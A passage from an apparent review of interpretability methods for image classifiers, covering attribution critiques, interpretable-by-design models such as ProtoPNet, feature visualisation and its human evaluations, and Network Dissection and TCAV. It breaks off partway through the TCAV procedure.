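Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". Some took a system's usefulness as proof that people could interpret it. Others declared a type of model, such as a list of rules, interpretable and then worked on making it more accurate. Neither approach lets researchers compare the interpretability of, for instance, a model that relies on a few features and one that relies on a few prototypes.

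Some researchers argued that people need explanations when nobody can completely specify a system's goals. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank may be unable to write down everything it means by a fair loan decision. An explanation can help a person notice what the specification left out. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not need one, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the result or because its mistakes do little harm.

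Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the evidence to match the claim. If a researcher claims that an explanation helps doctors, doctors should try it on real diagnoses. For more general claims, lay people can do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The cheapest option is to score explanations without people, using a formal measure such as sparsity, but this makes sense only after experiments with people have shown that the measure is a good substitute.

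Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed the possible units of an explanation, which they called "cognitive chunks". Their examples were raw features, features with a meaning (such as "chair" for a collection of pixels) and prototypes. Attribution maps, TCAV and ProtoPNet respectively use these three units, so the alternatives to pixels had been described nine months before TCAV. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to find out by experiment which units suit which users and tasks. They did not argue that concepts or prototypes were better than pixels.

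Zachary Lipton made a similar complaint at about the same time. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim were all reacting to a lack of consensus and rigour about what interpretability meant, what it was for and how to study it. By 2020 researchers had repaired or replaced many of the flawed methods, and the paper urged them to also work out why the flaws had arisen.

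The call for evidence had limited success. Meike Nauta and colleagues later reviewed more than 300 papers that had each introduced an explanation method at a major conference between 2014 and 2020. About a third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few attractive examples, and only about a fifth tested the method with users.

### Questions in the user's own terms

Kim and colleagues start from a mismatch of vocabulary. A network works with pixel values and activations, while people think about ears, stripes and colours. They describe the network's state as a vector in a space E_m, and human understanding as a space E_h whose axes are concepts that nobody has fully listed. To interpret the network is to find a function

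g: E_m → E_h

An attribution map highlights pixels, and the viewer still has to recognise what they show, such as ears. Kim and colleagues also objected that each map covers only one image and that users cannot choose which concept to ask about. For example, a map that does not separate colour from shape cannot show whether the red of a fire engine affects the classification.

They therefore set four goals for TCAV:

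- Accessibility: the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning.
- Customisation: the user can ask about any concept, including one that played no part in training the network.
- Plug-in readiness: the method works on an existing network without retraining or modifying it.
- Global quantification: a single number covers a whole class or set of images.

All four goals concern what a user can ask and how easily. They do not include faithfulness, although Kim and colleagues did test for it. An attribution method that passed every randomisation test would still fall short on customisation and global quantification.

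In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) list the randomisation results, the shifted inputs and the manipulated photographs among the technical problems with attribution. But they argue that the main difficulty is that an explanation in terms of raw features may mean little to a non-expert, and that more robust methods would not change this.

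Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, are more interested in the network than in its users. They object that maps of important regions do not explain what happens inside the model, and they want concepts to serve as a common alphabet for people and networks. This is a harder goal to reach, because a concept can be easy for a non-expert to understand even if the network does not use it.

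### Explanations that are part of the computation

Chen and colleagues wanted the explanation and the decision to be the same process. They argue that post hoc methods, including gradient maps and images synthesised to excite a unit, do not explain how a network makes its decisions. Ordinary training does not push a network towards being understandable, so a search for understandable patterns afterwards may well find nothing meaningful. Even a correct map shows only which pixels the network used, not how it used them. Their example is a map that highlights the right part of the picture when the network has given the wrong label, from which a developer could learn very little about what went wrong.

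Chen and colleagues' alternative, ProtoPNet, imitates how people justify a difficult identification. An ornithologist might identify a bird as a Florida jay because its head looks like a typical Florida jay's, and a radiologist might compare a suspected tumour with typical ones. ProtoPNet computes its class scores from such comparisons, so Chen and colleagues call it interpretable "rather than simply explainable".

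Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, turned this preference into a general argument. She argued that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, and that even a correct one can be too incomplete to be useful. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same attention map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually show a map only for the correct label, which hides the problem. Rudin blamed the tendency of such maps to highlight edges, so her complaint overlaps with the criticism based on the randomisation tests.

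Most of the argument concerns accuracy. Many people accept opaque models because they assume that readable ones perform worse. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by using the models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

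Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learned model with only three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

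Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset almost equally well, to explain why such simple models might exist in many fields. Because a dataset is finite, this set often contains many different models. If it is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can understand, although finding that model may take a lot of computation and expertise.

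Rudin suggests two laws. The first would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker law would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The case is strongest for data like the Broward County records, where the inputs are ages and numbers of arrests. Pixels have no such ready-made meaning, and Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. The evidence for images comes from ProtoPNet, which reached an accuracy of 89.58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against 89.30% for a similar network without prototypes. But Chen and colleagues had borrowed the design of a network with a published accuracy of 92.75%, which they could not reproduce.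 The comparison therefore shows that adding prototypes did not reduce accuracy relative to their own baseline, but not that an interpretable network can match the best opaque one.

Other researchers have raised objections that apply to Rudin's position, though not necessarily in reply to it. One is that it can mean replacing a model that already works, which Kim and colleagues' goal of plug-in readiness avoids. Another is that inherent interpretability must be tested, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, and this applies to ProtoPNet as much as to any other model. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for images (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), reports two problems with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then the class. The original versions could lose accuracy because all information had to pass through the concepts, and they sometimes used shortcuts that bypassed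 the concepts anyway. These findings do not answer Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations, but they make it less certain that a readable last step makes a whole image classifier readable.

### Groups, money and law

Much of the early work came from Google Brain, Rudin's group at Duke University, and David Bau and Antonio Torralba's group at MIT. Bau describes two traditions that help to place these groups. From the 1980s, statisticians restricted themselves to models that people could read, such as decision trees. Neural-network researchers trained an opaque model and examined it afterwards, much as a psychologist studies a mind. In 1986, for example, the researchers who popularised backpropagation trained a network to recognise symmetrical rows of pixels, looked at its weights and found that it had learned a method they could understand.

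Rudin's work belongs to the statisticians' tradition. The MIT group followed the other tradition when it scored how well single units in trained networks matched concepts such as "lamp". Chen and colleagues called such work useful but said they wanted explanations like those people give one another and did not need to interpret individual units. The groups were connected, however. Kim and Rudin had worked with Julie Shah on a 2014 method that explains groups of data by typical examples, and Chen and colleagues cite it as related work.

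DARPA's programme is often named as a cause of the boom in explanation research. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that its funding brought post hoc methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM into the mainstream and made interpretable designs an afterthought. The programme cannot have started this work, since LIME came out in February 2016 and the call for proposals in August. Defence money also supported research on interpretable designs. Rudin thanks DARPA among the funders of the article in which she criticises its chart, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge support from the US Department of Defense through an Air Force contract. These acknowledgements don't show whether the funders influenced the choice of method.

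Legal pressure made the research more urgent and helps to explain why the field grew, but it gave no reason to prefer concepts to heat maps. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected it to require explanations of some automated decisions by 2018. Rudin complains that the law requires only an explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A company might therefore comply by giving an explanation that misdescribes how its model works.

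That growth began before any of the new methods appeared. In February 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim searched Google Scholar and found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years. The search covered every kind of model and data, so it doesn't show how many papers dealt with images or which methods they used.

### Attribution after the change

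Attribution maps remained in wide use. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues treated them as one of four main families of explanation methods, alongside concept bottlenecks, prototypes and hybrids. They say the maps are popular because a developer can apply most of them to a finished network without changing it, and anyone can look at the result. Medical researchers have used them on photographs of the retina to study glaucoma and on chest X-rays to study pneumonia and COVID-19.

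Attribution maps raised the same doubts in medical imaging. One of the X-ray studies that Nguyen and colleagues review found that common methods, including Grad-CAM, often fell short on reproducibility or on sensitivity to the network's weights. In another, physicians rated maps made from a vision transformer's attention higher than Grad-CAM maps, though such ratings measure plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues recommend supplementing attribution with concepts and prototypes rather than replacing it, because a map cannot show whether the network has recognised a beak or merely a bright area.

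By 2026 some researchers thought the choice between these families had received too much attention. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that the field has spent more than a decade building and comparing methods but has hardly asked whether models are becoming easier to understand. They want researchers to use the existing tools to compare what different models represent and compute. They also want to know whether the people who rely on a model can understand it, especially independent evaluators rather than experts who see what they already expect. Answering that requires experiments, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for in 2017.

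Colin and colleagues consider the tools mature enough for this work. That seems optimistic for methods such as Guided Backpropagation, which produced similar maps for a trained Inception v3 and one with random weights. Such a method could hardly show which of two trained networks is easier to understand. The proposal is more convincing where researchers have first checked that a tool responds to the differences they want to measure.

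Afroogh and 48 co-authors go further and would abandon the framing of "explainable AI" (XAI) altogether, though they object only to post hoc explanations that are supposed to help users decide how far to trust an opaque model. They exclude models that are interpretable by design. Part of their evidence comes from Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most of these systems offered shallow explanations, and few let users interact with the model in the ways that contribute most to understanding.

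Their central argument is that neither detailed nor simple explanations give users a true understanding of a deep network. Most users cannot follow a detailed explanation, though it may be faithful, while a simple one that they can follow leaves out or distorts what the network does.

The dilemma is less severe if a simple statement can be faithful about one aspect of a model. "Removing the snow changes the label in 95 of 100 wolf photographs" is easy to understand, and an experiment can verify it. It leaves out nearly everything else about the network, but a user who wants to know whether the classifier depends on snow does not need the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

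Afroogh and colleagues want domain experts to test and certify a system's predictions, instead of users being given explanations. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is also an argument against Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, although Afroogh and colleagues agree that simple models are preferable where they perform well enough. The comparison depends on tests that cover the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them could pass tests that use only photographs taken in winter.

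The other three parts of their programme are a theory of what counts as knowledge about AI systems, designs for particular groups of users, and "model-centered interpretability", the technical study of a network's internals. Developers could therefore keep looking for concepts in a network's activations, as long as they did not present the results to users as reasons to trust its predictions.

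## Images synthesised to show what a unit responds to

Unlike attribution, which starts from a photograph, feature visualisation starts from the network. A program synthesises an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, a technique called activation maximisation. If the image is covered in fur, that part probably responds to fur.

### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique for networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. The obvious way to find out what a unit has learned is to collect the training images that activate it most. But then somebody has to decide how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. Erhan and colleagues searched among all possible images instead:

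x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. They set ρ to the average length of the training images, because otherwise the program could raise the activation simply by multiplying every pixel by a larger number. A first-layer unit computes w·x, so its solution is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own filter. For deeper units there is no such formula, and the program has to climb:

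1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Move the image a small step in that direction: x ← x + η ∂h/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The network's weights stay fixed while the image is adjusted. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit. Most led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a deep unit's activation could have many separate peaks. Most patterns also activated the unit they were made for much more than other units.

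Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class logits of a convolutional network in 2013. Later versions usually replace the fixed length with a penalty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective as

x* = arg max [L(x) − λR(x)]

L is the response to maximise, R measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight of R. L can be the activation of one neuron, the average of a channel over all positions, or a logit. It can also be the dot product h·v of a layer's activations h with a vector v, which gives an image for a direction rather than a single channel. R can be, for example, the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

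### Where the noise comes from and how to suppress it

Without a penalty or some other restraint, the image fills with noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning their brightness changes within a pixel or two. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) relates them to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Photographs contain little high-frequency content, so training on them probably does little to correct a network's responses to such patterns.

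Olah and colleagues don't fully understand the patterns, but they think an important cause is filters that move more than one pixel at a time. ResNet's 7-by-7 first-layer filters move two pixels at a time, so each filter covers a given pixel from 16, 12 or 9 positions, depending on whether the pixel's row and column are odd or even. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular checkerboard, and following it for hundreds of steps adds this pattern to the image. Blurring the image after each step or penalising its total variation removes such noise but also weakens real edges.

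Random transformations do less damage. Before each step, the program slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, then uses the gradient for the altered version to increase the response. Over many steps, this maximises E[L(τ(x))], the average response across random transformations τ. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, but an ear is still recognisable after it moves. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

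They also changed how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine stripes. The program can store the strengths z of these waves instead of the pixels, and multiply them by factors w that are larger for broad waves:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up into an image. In plain gradient ascent the factor applies twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and again when z is turned back into pixels. If a broad wave has ten times the factor of a fine one, the same gradient changes the broad wave 100 times as much. The maxima stay where they were, but the ascent produces broad shapes long before fine noise. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different maxima.

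A learned prior restrains the image much more. A developer trains a second network, the generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the program then adjusts those numbers by gradient ascent to increase the unit's response. This gives the most photorealistic results. However, a generator trained on photographs might add a whole dog around a patch of fur, and a viewer could not tell which network had added the head. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors for this reason. Weaker restraints have the same drawback to a lesser degree, since anything that makes the image look more natural also adds something that did not come from the unit.

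### From single channels to atlases

The methods improved quickly between 2013 and 2017. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get more recognisable images, and by 2017 Olah and colleagues had published readable images for every channel of GoogLeNet. They argued that synthesised images separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. The photographs that activate an aeroplane unit most may all contain sky, but gradient ascent adds sky only if sky raises the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds that researchers can run more controlled experiments with synthesised images because they choose what the images contain.

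A single synthesised image can still give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet channel, the image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

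*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied the method to combinations of channels, treating the activations at each position of a photograph as a vector and synthesising a small image for each vector. These images form a grid that shows what the network detected in each part of the photograph. Google also released Lucid, the software used to make the images, with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser.

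*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extended this from one photograph to a million. The program takes the activations of a GoogLeNet layer at one random position per ImageNet photograph, which gives a million vectors of, for example, 512 numbers each. A standard algorithm lays the vectors out on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The program then divides the plane into cells, averages the vectors in each cell and synthesises one image per average. It labels each cell with the class that the cell most supports, estimated by multiplying activations by gradients.

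In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads merge into fur, then into legs, ground, beaches and water. The cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the main difference between the two classes is the water or buildings in the background. The atlas also helped to explain why adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale can change the label to "great white shark". But an atlas contains only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and a smooth path across the plane may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions.

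### Larger networks and transformers

Most of this work used GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues found that the method of 2017 failed on newer networks, however many transformations they added. The images it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, makes that impossible. It describes each wave by its magnitude r, which is how strong the wave is, and its phase φ, which is how far it is shifted. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and changes only the phases:

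x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The idea behind MACO comes from experiments on human vision, in which phase mattered more than magnitude for recognising objects. MACO needs no penalty and only two random alterations, cropping and added noise.

Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the older method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. This test measures whether an image is typical of its class, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. An image that revealed a shortcut peculiar to one network would score badly. Fel and colleagues concede that images may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to reveal such shortcuts. In one comparison, dropping the crops and the noise raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less natural.

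Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used a Fourier method without fixed magnitudes on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the transformer, they treated each entry of the patch vectors as a channel and combined its activations over all patches. The transformer's early layers produced dots, lines and stripes. Its class images were more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the way a transformer combines information from the whole image. The method may also work less well on transformers, as Fel and colleagues had reported. Example images are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

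By 2025 other researchers were using diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures by gradually removing noise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that two of these methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, steer the diffusion model with text prompts and so lose whatever the prompt does not express. They steer it directly by the activation s(x) and aim to sample pictures with probability

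q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, β is the strength of the steering and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, a picture with an activation of 5 gains a factor of about 20 over one with an activation of 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same average activation is closer to natural images, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They apply the method to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. But p(x) has to come from the diffusion model, so the objection to learned priors still applies, even though β makes the trade-off explicit.

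### Units with several meanings

One GoogLeNet channel in *Feature Visualization* responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A single synthesised image may show only one of the things a unit responds to, and someone who sees a cat will wrongly label the unit a cat detector. The term that rewards differences between images can bring out the others, but it can also produce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

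A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting them share units. Two channels could, for example, represent three things with these activations:

| In the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Channel 1 responds to cats and cars, and channel 2 to violins and cars, but together the channels distinguish cats, violins and cars. The scheme fails for a picture of a cat next to a violin, which gives both channels an activation of 1, much as a large car would. It therefore works best for things that rarely appear together.

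If the hypothesis is right, a single channel is often the wrong thing to visualise. Activation maximisation works just as well for the direction (0.7, 0.7), but researchers have to find that direction first. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often produced images that made sense, though less often than single channels did. They said they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions. Zhou and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, do the same for six vision transformers and use MACO to show people what the directions respond to.

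### What people can predict from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict a channel's response. Participants saw either synthesised images or ImageNet images that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly or very weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Borowski and colleagues made the task easy by choosing these two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

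In the first experiment, ten participants answered 82% of trials correctly with the synthesised images, where guessing would give 50%. With natural photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they answered 92% correctly. They were also more confident with the photographs, and their correct answers were nearly four seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the result, at 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored about 65% with synthesised images and 73% with photographs.

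Participants could therefore learn something from synthesised images, but more from ordinary photographs. Testing participants on photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network treats natural images. However, the test does not measure the advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed for synthesised images. If a unit responds to wings and the photographs also show sky, a participant can choose the right photograph by the sky, without knowing that the unit responds to wings.

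*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) addressed this directly in a second experiment by much the same group. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to wings rather than sky would choose the copy with the wings uncovered.

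Each of the 323 online participants saw one kind of reference image or none. Those without references were right 60% of the time. Those shown synthesised images were right 67% of the time, and those shown photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture did about equally well. The two lead authors also took the test and did only slightly better. A participant who always chose the version in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any reference images. The squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly what mattered, which limited how well anyone could do. Still, there was no evidence that synthesised images convey causes better than photographs do.

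Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the 2020 task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs, participants answered about 80% correctly for every network, and neither size nor more training data helped. Participants did worse with synthesised images than with photographs for every network tested with both, which excluded the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to synthesise images for them. Colin and colleagues later showed that participants can partly solve this kind of task by elimination, to a degree that varies between networks,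 so small differences in score between networks mean little.

For two of the networks, participants also did a slightly harder version of the task, in which they compared photographs from about the 99th percentile of activation with photographs from about the 1st, rather than the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but that told them little about how it responds to the rest of ImageNet.

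All three experiments synthesised images with the 2017 method or a close variant. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people, using the task with covered squares and the class units of three networks. Participants chose significantly better with MACO images than with images from the older method, which were not significantly better than no images. The experiment did not include photographs as references, so it cannot show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do.

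### Networks altered to mislead

If a synthesised image shows what a unit responds to, then changing the image should require changing the unit's behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it does not. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthesised image shows a doughnut. They took an existing feather unit F and an existing doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images in the course of synthesis. The wiring amounts to

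A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. During synthesis E is 0, the feather term is zero, and A equals D. The trick works at every step of the climb because the image begins as noise and never comes to resemble a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give every class unit of GoogLeNet the synthesised image of a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E was right more than 99% of the time. They also made the *Mona Lisa* appear as the synthesised image for units. A second method needs no such classifier. It adds units to a ResNet that stay at zero unless activations are higher than any training image produces, as they usually are for synthesised images. All 512 channels of a layer then had nearly the same synthesised image,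 and accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues used such tricks mainly to show that a network can process synthesised images and photographs differently, though a company could use them to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. To find out whether ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image differently, they synthesised images for the classes of an unmodified GoogLeNet and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score for synthesised images was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a synthesised cat and a photographed cat differed about as much as those for photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

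Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence supports. Two photographs of aeroplanes usually both show sky, which a synthesised image may leave out because it does not raise the logit. Edges and colours can also differ without affecting what the image shows about a class. These differences do not as easily explain the low similarity in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. The test also covers only class units and the 2017 method, so it provides little evidence about images for hidden channels.

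At best, activation maximisation finds the images that give a unit's highest and lowest activation, along with those two values. It doesn't show how the unit responds to images in between. Suppose a unit depends only on the brightness x of the image, from 0 to 1. The functions x, x¹⁰ and x^0.1 all have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5 they equal 0.5, 0.001 and 0.93.

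For a unit with lowest activation f_min and highest activation f_max, a user who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of interpreting the visualisations can guarantee, for every neural network, a smaller error in predicting activations, or even a correct judgement of whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This holds even if the function is assumed to be convex or to always rise with its inputs. A guarantee is possible for a linear function of one variable, but not of two or more. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on attribution, this result concerns the worst case. Real units are evidently easier to interpret, since participants reached 82% in the first experiment of 2020. But the theorem does allow for failures like the sharp drop in their accuracy on less extreme photographs.

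### Synthesised images as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues used the images to suggest ideas and never presented them as proof. They wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". In their account of the fur channel, they took an idea from the synthesised images and then checked it against photographs. Borowski and colleagues describe this as a natural-science approach, in which researchers study a network closely and keep a claim until something refutes it. On this view, the fact that an image can mislead matters little as long as someone tests what it suggests. Researchers who study circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a task together, use synthesised images this way alongside other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, and recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

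The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why anyone should look for hypotheses in synthesised images when photographs are easier to obtain and participants learned more from them. The best reason is that photographs are limited to what the dataset contains. Few photographs show a whale next to a baseball, but the atlas led to a prediction about that combination, which anyone could check by pasting one into a picture of the other.

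Olah and colleagues also expected synthesised images and photographs to work better together, and Colin and colleagues showed their participants both. But in the 2021 experiment with covered squares, people who saw five photographs and four synthesised images did no better than people who saw only one kind.

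## Testing a network for concepts that a person chooses

Someone who looks at a synthesised image has to decide what it shows. Researchers can instead begin with a list of concepts, such as "lamp" or "striped", and measure how well each one matches something inside the network. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares concepts with single units. TCAV, from the same year, searches the activations of a whole layer for a direction that matches a concept, then estimates whether moving in that direction would raise the logit of a class.

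### Labels for single units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels units automatically, using pictures in which people have already marked a wide range of concepts. The researchers merged several existing datasets into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

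The method scores each unit by how well it outlines each concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region M where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with the concept, adding up pixels over the dataset:

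IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 800 pixels as "lamp" and the two regions share 300, the IoU is 300/1,500 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient because two regions of equal size meet it when about 8% of each overlaps. Raising or lowering the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

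Online raters checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For the interpretable units of the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

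The most important experiment tested whether single units deserve labels at all. Earlier research had reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation:

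g(Qᵀ · Q f(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated network therefore makes exactly the same predictions, but it had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. This agrees with Olah and colleagues' impression that single channels produce meaningful images more often than random directions do. It also shows that a network's accuracy does not determine how many readable units it has.

Bau and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but greatly reduced its number of concept detectors. They suspect that this helps the network rotate its activations while it learns. ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Early layers mainly had detectors for colours and textures, and later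 layers for objects and their parts.

A unit's label depends on the pictures used to choose it as well as on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of one scene classifier twice, using two of the datasets that make up Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 units the two labels were very different. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Such a unit's score for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04, which suggests that most of these units did not respond to both things.

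Even a correct label doesn't show how a unit affects the classification. Network Dissection does not use the logits, so it can find a unit that detects lamps without showing whether lamps make the network more likely to predict "bedroom".

### From example images to a TCAV score

TCAV addresses this with a derivative. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" proceeds as follows:

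1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 images of a concept.
2. Choose a layer and record its activations f(x) for each image as one long vector.
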